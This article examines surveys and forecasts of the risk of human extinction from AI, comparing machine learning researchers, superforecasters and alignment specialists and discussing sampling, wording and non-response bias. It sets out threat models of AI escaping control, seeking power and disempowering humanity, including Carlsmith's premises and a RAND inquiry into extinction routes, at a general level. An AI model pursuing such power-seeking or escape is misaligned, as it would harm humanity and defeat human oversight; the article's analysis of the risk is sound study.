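# Whose judgement counts as expert opinion on the risk of human extinction from AI

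## Why does it matter which experts are asked about AI and extinction?

Some researchers and public figures believe that artificial intelligence could one day cause human extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, so governments, journalists and campaigners turn to expert opinion, usually in the form of a percentage. But there is no established profession of experts on this risk. A commenter in the online forum thread *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* pointed out that AI risk is not a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear who its experts should be. Several groups have some claim to be the experts, and they give very different answers.

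Machine learning researchers publish work on AI methods, whether or not they study the dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the views on extinction risk of people who had published at six leading AI venues, collected in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Alignment specialists try to make advanced AI do what people intend, or work more broadly on reducing existential risk from AI. Their figure below comes from a poll of 59 leaders and thinkers in that community. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. A group of them took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and Hadshar, writing with the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the group's forecasts on AI.

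| Group | Median answer | Outcome in the question | Time horizon | Date of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers (1,321) | 5% | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | October 2023 |
| Alignment specialists (59) | 25% | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Before 2100 | February 2026 |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2100 | June to October 2022 |

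The highest figure is about 66 times the lowest. Some of that gap must come from differences between the questions, since no two rows have the same combination of outcome, horizon and date. The superforecasters also gave their last answers a month before the release of ChatGPT. But the questions can't explain the whole gap, because 29 AI specialists in the XPT answered the same question as the superforecasters over the same months, and their median was 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' median. The ESPAI question's lack of a time limit also seems to matter little, since the median was again 5% when Grace and colleagues gave other respondents a version limited to the next 100 years.

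### What the questions were about

Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a survey sets a threshold, such as the XPT's 5,000 survivors. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which people could live through, perhaps comfortably. Two of the three rows above count either outcome as a yes, so a high answer doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of extinction. One respondent in the 2026 poll, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Reporting the poll's 25% as the chance that everybody dies would misrepresent that person's view.

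In the forecasting studies, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. The superforecasters gave this a 2.13% chance by 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction. Elsewhere the word can cover much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", began at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, among other markers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if present practices continue. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%. The two results cannot be compared directly, because the thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of about 800 and a purely financial loss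 could qualify as catastrophic on Saeri and colleagues' scale.

The loosest of these terms is p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential disaster, often with no stated definition or date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two long-standing critics of advanced AI development. The figures in such lists mostly answer different questions. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three examples. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave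 no time frame in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's estimate might well be gloomier than Irving's, depending on how far ahead Irving was looking.

### Median and mean

One group's answers to one question can support several accurate headlines. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, the middle answer when they are ranked, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by the number of people, is 81 ÷ 5 = 16.2%. If the most worried person now says 95% instead of 65%, the mean rises to 22.2% and the median stays at 5%. Statisticians call answers like these skewed, because most are low and a few much higher ones raise the mean.

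The real answers follow the same pattern as the toy example. The 1,321 researchers in ESPAI gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A writer can accurately say that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, or at 16%. A writer can also report the share who gave at least 10%, which lay between 41% and 51% across the three versions of the extinction question. These accounts leave quite different impressions.

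Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is the risk someone would expect if they picked one respondent at random and trusted that person completely, which may be a fair description of a reader with no idea whom to believe. However, a handful of people who answer 100% without much thought can raise the mean a lot. The table at the start uses medians throughout; the mean for the alignment specialists was 34%.

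### How people come to be in the sample

A sampling frame is the list of people from whom a survey draws its participants. ESPAI's frame was the little over 20,000 people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and whose email addresses Grace and colleagues could find. The 2026 poll's frame was the guest list of a meeting on existential risk. The choice of frame affects the results a good deal, because the reasons people are on the list can also influence their answers.

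A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way people enter a group or a survey is related to their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before an event on the subject at Harvard University, attendees answered a question adapted from ESPAI. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The paper attributes part of the gap to self-selection, but it also lists other possible causes, including that the question was slightly altered, that attendees chose among bands instead of giving any number they liked, and that AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The attendees were not an expert population, meaning a group whose views are reported as expert opinion. But surveys of alignment specialists have a version of the same problem, because people seldom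 take up work on a danger they consider imaginary.

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't, and it is easy to underestimate. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, 250 of whom are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried researchers reply and 10% of the others do, each group returns 75 answers. The response rate is 15%, and half the respondents are worried, although only a quarter of the researchers invited are. ESPAI also had a response rate of 15%, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs of non-response bias and found none that would change the results much. The example shows only how large the bias can be when few people respond.

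### Breaking the claim into links

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and later regretted it. The survey, van Erven complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, dwelt on human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would come about. Whatever one thinks of the survey, a lone percentage does hide several separate judgements. For AI to cause extinction, roughly four things have to happen:

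1. People build very capable AI.
2. The AI escapes human control, or somebody misuses it.
3. Institutions fail to stop the harm.
4. The harm kills everyone.

Each link's probability assumes that the earlier links have held, and the probability of the whole chain is the product of them all. Someone who gives the links 80%, 30%, 20% and 25% gets a total of 1.2%. Expertise on one link can therefore only set an upper limit on the risk. A person who knew for certain that the chance of very capable AI was 80% could conclude only that the risk of extinction is between zero and 80%, a range too wide to be informative.

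Machine learning researchers and company staff who see models before release know most about whether and how people might build AI that could cause human extinction. Even on this question, their knowledge has limits. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how the technology develops.

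Alignment specialists study loss of control, which many other AI experts have barely encountered. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms. The survey found that 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which is research on supervising AI whose work humans struggle to check. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other experts with standard machine learning concepts, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Specialists in pathogens or computer security probably have more to offer on misuse than either group.

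A career spent training neural networks gives no special insight into whether institutions would fail, because that is a question about governments, companies, armies and markets. Political scientists, economists and policy scholars study these, and superforecasters have built their records largely by forecasting geopolitical events.

People who study nuclear war, disease and climate have written about the last link, and *Extinction of the human species* reviews their work. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes one such inquiry in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesised that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Launching every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than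 800,000 alive, though a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The team judged extinction very hard to bring about but possible.

However, they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response to the RAND work, argues that once humans have lost control, killing them all becomes far easier and need not happen quickly. Both points can be true, because the difficulty of the final step depends on how completely the earlier safeguards have failed. A specialist in pathogens therefore can't judge it alone. The final step also matters more to some of the surveys than to others. The superforecasters' figure in the opening table requires all four links, but the other two figures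 don't, because they cover disempowerment, which doesn't require the final step.

No group covers the whole chain, but splitting it up shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses six premises instead of four links, all for the period up to 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later had superforecasters estimate the same premises, and Carlsmith compared the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

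| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of advanced AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
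| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the three premises closest to the technology. The two columns nearly agree over the first four rows, which multiply to about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Almost all of the disagreement is in the last two rows, which multiply to 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the superforecasters. The first of these depends largely on whether humans would contain the damage, which is where knowledge of machine learning helps least. Carlsmith remarks that the second is substantially a matter of ethics, and it is hard to say what a forecasting record shows about someone's judgement on ethics.

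A known weakness of this method is that people may not adjust their later answers for the assumption that the earlier premises held, which tends to make the product too low. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, compared with about 5% for Carlsmith. The breakdown is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the total risk.

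### Why cite an expert at all

Some of the confusion over whose opinion counts arises because people want it for different purposes. One purpose is to estimate the probability of extinction. This requires people who understand the steps by which AI could cause extinction and can turn that knowledge into numbers. They don't need to represent any larger group, so ten accurate forecasters would be more useful than a thousand inaccurate professors.

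Another purpose is to show that concern exists within a field. For this, the sampling frame and response rate matter most, and the respondents' accuracy doesn't matter. A large survey of machine learning researchers suits this purpose well, even if its respondents forecast badly. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and Karanam argues that their answers were valuable for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not for predicting what will happen. Superforecasters can't serve this purpose, however accurate they are, because their opinions don't show what AI researchers think.

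The remaining purpose is to report what insiders believe. If the head of alignment at a leading AI company sees a serious chance of extinction, the public has an interest in knowing it, whether or not the estimate is accurate. This does not require a sample of experts, but readers need to know what the person has seen and what they stand to gain or lose by speaking.

Advocates often conflate the three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI pose a significant threat, and supports it with different kinds of evidence. It cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that concern exists, but not how common it is, because they don't count the people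 who didn't sign. The paper also cites a 20% estimate from the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, which is one person's probability of an outcome that "turns out catastrophic", and warnings from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which show what insiders believe.

Only the ESPAI result in that collection measures how opinion divides within a field. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Whether this amounts to consensus depends on how small a chance of extinction counts as a significant threat. If 5% is enough, Grace and colleagues found a majority, since 58% of respondents gave at least that chance.

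## What do machine learning researchers say, and does it depend on who answers and what is asked?

Most headlines about machine learning researchers' views on extinction risk are based on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, of the research organisation AI Impacts, led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the latest with published results.

For that round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers at the six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

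The team wanted replies from people with no special interest in AI risk, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they also offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied a good deal more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the pay was nearly $190 an hour.

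To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents. Nearly everyone answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about outcomes like extinction. Grace and colleagues worded these slightly differently to see how much the wording mattered.

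| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

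The medians are close together but not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the third row can't be more likely than the one in the second, yet its median was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one of these versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

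The first row is also odd, because the general question produced the lowest mean. One would expect it to produce the highest, since it assumes very advanced AI and covers extremely bad outcomes of any kind. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their answers. All this suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind, and that the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

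In the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes. More than half (55%) said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now. Someone can consistently expect AI to turn out well, think public concern comes mostly from misunderstandings, and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

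It is unclear how much of that one in twenty is literal extinction, because the direct questions also covered disempowerment. Grace acknowledges this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics of the survey, and thinks extinction's share may be low. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems.

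### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He complained to Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and argued that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many sceptics did the same, the results would suffer from non-response bias.

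ESPAI's own numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of respondents are concerned, which is roughly the share who gave at least 10%, and that concerned researchers are *k* times as likely to reply as the others. Dividing the concerned respondents by *k* removes their advantage, so the true share among everyone who received an invitation is:

(0.4 ÷ *k*) ÷ (0.4 ÷ *k* + 0.6)

| How many times as likely concerned researchers are to reply (*k*) | True share who are concerned |
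|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 18% |

Even with a threefold difference, nearly a fifth of researchers, a sizeable minority, would still give at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction.

The median is more sensitive to who replied. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If those people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else (response rates of 17.5% and 12.5%, for example), they would make up only half of the researchers on the list, and any stronger bias would put the median for the whole list below 5%. A difference in response rates that small would be very hard to detect.

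AI Impacts can fairly conclusively rule out one version of the charge, that sceptics started the survey and quit in disapproval when extinction came up. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace also calculates that both sets of extinction questions would still have a median of 5% if all the missing answers had come from the least worried people.

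That reply doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and answered none. Grace estimates that they made up around 15% of everyone who looked. If all of them would have given less than 5% in the general question, the share giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. But that assumption is extreme. People could see three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of those who left probably did so for other reasons.

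Sceptics may also have ignored the email because they recognised the survey or its organisers. In the 2024 round, Grace's team gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that reasons like this could account for at most about a tenth of non-respondents. If a tenth did have such reasons, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the true share giving at least 5% would be about 53% instead of 58%. But the estimate of a tenth is little more than a guess, because it is based on only 12 answers.

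There was probably some response bias among worried researchers as well. Grace reports that people who work on AI safety are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a handful wrote in to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited. However, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs. Even if every one of them had given at least 5% in the general question, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too.

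Grace's best evidence against a large selection bias comes from respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought. Their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. People who had barely considered the topic are unlikely to have taken part because they were alarmed about it, especially when they were offered $50. A large bias is therefore unlikely, although a vague unease about AI might have made some people slightly more willing to open the email.

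The same evidence makes the 5% less useful as an estimate of the risk. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and its example of "a little" was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. An estimate based on so little thought is some evidence of attitudes in the field, but almost none of whether AI will cause extinction. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. Either thinking about it makes people more worried, or worried people think about it more, and Grace and colleagues say the survey can't show which.

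They also compared 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't, using public information about each. Researchers in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. These differences were big enough to shift a median, but they seem to have involved traits with little bearing on the answers. Respondents from industry and from academia, for example, both gave a median of 5%. Researchers in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and respondents with a first degree from an Asian university gave a median of 10%, so on this count a more representative sample would have been slightly more worried. Comparing jobs and citation counts can't reveal whether people who replied held different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't.

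Grace and colleagues cite a survey by another team that provides a partial check on ESPAI's results. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and others approached 2,652 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20%) replied. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap could come from the year, the wording around the question or the mix of people who replied. Together, the surveys support a median between 2% and 10%, with a substantial minority of respondents giving 10% or above.

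### What worries researchers most

The University College London team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to give probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that the public debate gives existential risk far more prominence than researchers do.

The team downloaded the details of 43,325 papers from a large online repository, in four subject categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers had 165,226 authors in total. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment.

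Accounts of the London survey give two response rates, both correct, because they count people at different stages. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 7.6% of those invited (7,595 people) started the survey within a month. AI Impacts, comparing the survey unfavourably with ESPAI, uses the share whose answers were analysed, which is about 4%. Only 5,318 people finished, and the team analysed 4,260 of them, leaving out those who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. The fairest comparison uses the same stage for both surveys. In ESPAI, 15% of those contacted entered at least one answer and 14% reached the last question, while in the London survey 7.6% started and 5.3% finished.

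Anyone who dismisses ESPAI because only 15% replied therefore has more reason to be cautious about the London results. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their sample was probably somewhat self-selected, since people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly typical of the field.

The two surveys broadly agree on the overall balance of good and bad. In the first release of the London results, covered by Tech Brew (2025), 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought them roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The surveys seem to conflict on extinction. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry, O'Donovan and colleagues classed only 3.4%, or about 126 people, as naming existential risk.

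The figure is low partly because the answers were spread widely. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth out of about fifty, close behind inequality and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

The 3.4% figure also reflects how the team sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. The latter included one researcher's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. ESPAI's direct questions counted severe and permanent disempowerment alongside extinction. Combined, the three categories would hold up to 8.4% of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one, and would rank fourth, just behind misinformation.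 Not everyone who worries about control has extinction in mind, so the share of answers that raised the worries ESPAI asked about is probably between 3.4% and 8.4%.

Even the lower figure is compatible with a median of 5% among the same people. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes extinction and a 95% chance that it fills the next election campaign with fake videos. That researcher may well worry most about misinformation, because it is almost certain and will happen soon. If all researchers thought this way, the median would be 5% and none would name extinction as their greatest worry. Somebody who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still worry about it most, because so much is at stake.

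ESPAI offers some direct evidence that researchers hold both attitudes. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other problem. Most respondents also gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The London team's article for a wider audience, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because respondents could name only one worry, and those who named something else may also worry about extinction. It would be just as wrong to cite ESPAI's 5% as proof that extinction is machine learning researchers' main worry.

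In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the AI experts who answered Field's survey, many of whom hardly knew the basic concepts of AI safety, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A writer could report that 3%, 36%, 58% or 78% of researchers take the danger seriously, depending on whether "seriously" means considering it the greatest worry, finding it plausible, giving it at least a 5% chance, or agreeing that researchers should be concerned about it. The samples also differ, but much of the spread comes from these differences in meaning.

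### Can researchers see into the future?

O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to ESPAI, which is that it treats researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" and asks them to predict things that nobody can know. They also argue that turning opinions into probabilities reveals very little about how diverse and uncertain those opinions are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks in other terms. They draw on the sociology of technology, including Donald MacKenzie's work, which suggests that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, a precise figure from AI researchers gives a false impression of what they know.

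ESPAI's results lend this objection some support. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. These should be nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. If a change of wording can move the date by almost 70 years, there is little reason to trust the same people's probabilities for something as remote as extinction.

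Research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a still larger effect. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The much lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". ESPAI's respondents may also have typed 5% when they meant a tiny probability.

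Grace doubts that the median is an accident of the format. AI Impacts points out that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those were failed attempts at tiny numbers too. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show that machine learning researchers would stick to their answers after seeing the lightning example, and only repeating the experiment on them could settle that.

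Grace largely concedes the criticism that researchers can't predict the future. The FAQ calls the forecasts rough estimates and experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, but defends collecting them on two grounds. First, the survey shows that some people who work on AI are worried about extinction. People have often assumed that none are, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, even if they never state it, because a decision to hurry a technology along or to regulate it carefully already assumes something about how dangerous it is. Grace prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

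The first argument succeeds because it uses the answers only as a record of opinion, so O'Donovan and colleagues could accept it without giving up their objection. The second is weaker. Somebody does have to guess, but it doesn't follow that machine learning researchers guess better than, say, forecasters or people who study how governments handle dangerous technologies.

O'Donovan and colleagues are also a little unfair about diversity. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers along with the medians, and it is very wide, with one in ten respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. They also asked about misinformation, inequality, biased AI systems and authoritarian control. The London survey is better at revealing concerns that its designers might not have thought to list, such as hype or the industry's pursuit of profit. But its question about the greatest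 worry doesn't measure how likely people think anything is, so it can't show whether researchers put the chance of extinction at one in twenty or one in a million.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Surveys of "AI researchers" or "AI experts" have recruited quite different people. O'Donovan and colleagues compare their own survey with ESPAI and three others: one by Luye Bao and colleagues (2025), one of AAAI members, and one by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.

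| Survey | Who took part | Responses | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Forecasts, including extinction |
| University College London, 2024 | Authors of papers in four AI-related categories of an online repository | 4,260 | Worries, benefits and responsibilities |
| Bao and colleagues | Authors of AI articles in Web of Science, a database of academic publications | 2,352 | Perceived risks and benefits |
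| AAAI | Members of the association | 475 | The state of the field |
| Pew | People whom Pew calls "AI experts" | 1,013 | AI's effects on society, and its regulation |

ESPAI has the most selective sampling frame. It requires a recent peer-reviewed paper at a leading venue, which is a reasonable test of whether someone does serious work on AI methods but excludes people whose employers don't let them publish.

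The London team surveyed a much broader group than ESPAI did. They drew their list from a repository that accepts papers before peer review, partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it. The list also included social scientists who study AI's effects and scientists who apply AI in other fields. A climate scientist who once used a neural network could be on it, but would be unlikely to be on ESPAI's. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and about 5% said it does only slightly.

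Bao and colleagues wrote only to corresponding authors, the people listed as contacts on papers, and about 8% replied. AAAI members have joined a professional association, which is a different qualification from having published recently. Pew's label, "AI expert", is the hardest to interpret because it could describe an engineer, a lawyer or an executive.

Within machine learning, the choice of whom to survey may not change the answers much. When Grace and colleagues expanded their survey from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to the others. Employers seem to matter for some questions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also found large differences according to what researchers expect of the technology.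 About 5% of those who consider human-level AI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. A survey with a higher proportion of researchers who consider human-level AI inevitable would therefore find more worry about extinction, even if everyone surveyed were equally well qualified.

The other three surveys can't confirm or refute ESPAI's 5%, because the results that O'Donovan and colleagues report from them include no probability of extinction. They do give some evidence on whether researchers are simply for or against AI. Bao and colleagues sorted respondents into types and found that the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. This is consistent with the ESPAI respondents who gave some probability to both extremes.

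The AAAI survey is sometimes relevant to extinction, though less directly. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas). That view is a reason to think extinction is further off, but not necessarily that it is less likely in the end, since other approaches might succeed.

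### Has opinion shifted since 2023?

ESPAI's results were fairly stable up to 2023, though answers became slightly less extreme. The median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents in 2023 expected machines to match people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents in 2022 had. So shorter timelines didn't make researchers as a group more worried about extinction, at least over those 14 months.

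The 2024 round might show later changes, but its results do not appear to have been published. When AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ, which Grace appears to have written late that year. The London survey is not much newer than ESPAI. Tech Brew noted that the team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Both sets of answers are now more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

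The one hint that opinion has shifted comes from a survey of AI researchers described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In ESPAI three years earlier, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. But the two questions differ. ESPAI offered no option to stop, and it asked about all AI projects, so a respondent could have wanted frontier companies to slow down while welcoming faster progress in medical AI, for example. The newer result also can't be taken as evidence that machine learning researchers have changed their minds until it is established how the survey found its respondents and how many people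 declined to answer.

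## Are alignment specialists the best informed, or the already convinced?

Many of the machine learning researchers in ESPAI had given extinction little thought before the survey. Alignment specialists think about it for a living, so they are the obvious people to ask instead. However, they may have entered the field because they were already worried, rather than becoming worried because of what they learned there.

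The 25% median for this group comes from a 2026 poll of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, runs the event. The organisers published only the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication. The middle half of these answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among machine learning researchers in ESPAI.

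The question asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment without mentioning AI, so it covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. One respondent thought extinction fairly hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Nobody's figure for AI alone can be higher than their figure for all causes, so the group's median for AI is at most 25%. Respondents also had different ideas of disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

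### Who gets invited

When the organisers posted the results on an online forum, several people objected to the guest list. One commenter guessed that the circle the guests were drawn from accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The same commenter complained that the organisers had recommended memos by prominent members of that circle, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as what the field's leaders think.

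Another commenter named five camps outside the group: academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, people at Anthropic, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and the camp around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

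The organiser accepted that the guest list leaned towards one cluster of views, as one might expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser also thought the answers showed a wide range of opinion, which they do, but a group whose members disagree widely can still be far more worried overall than the people it left out.

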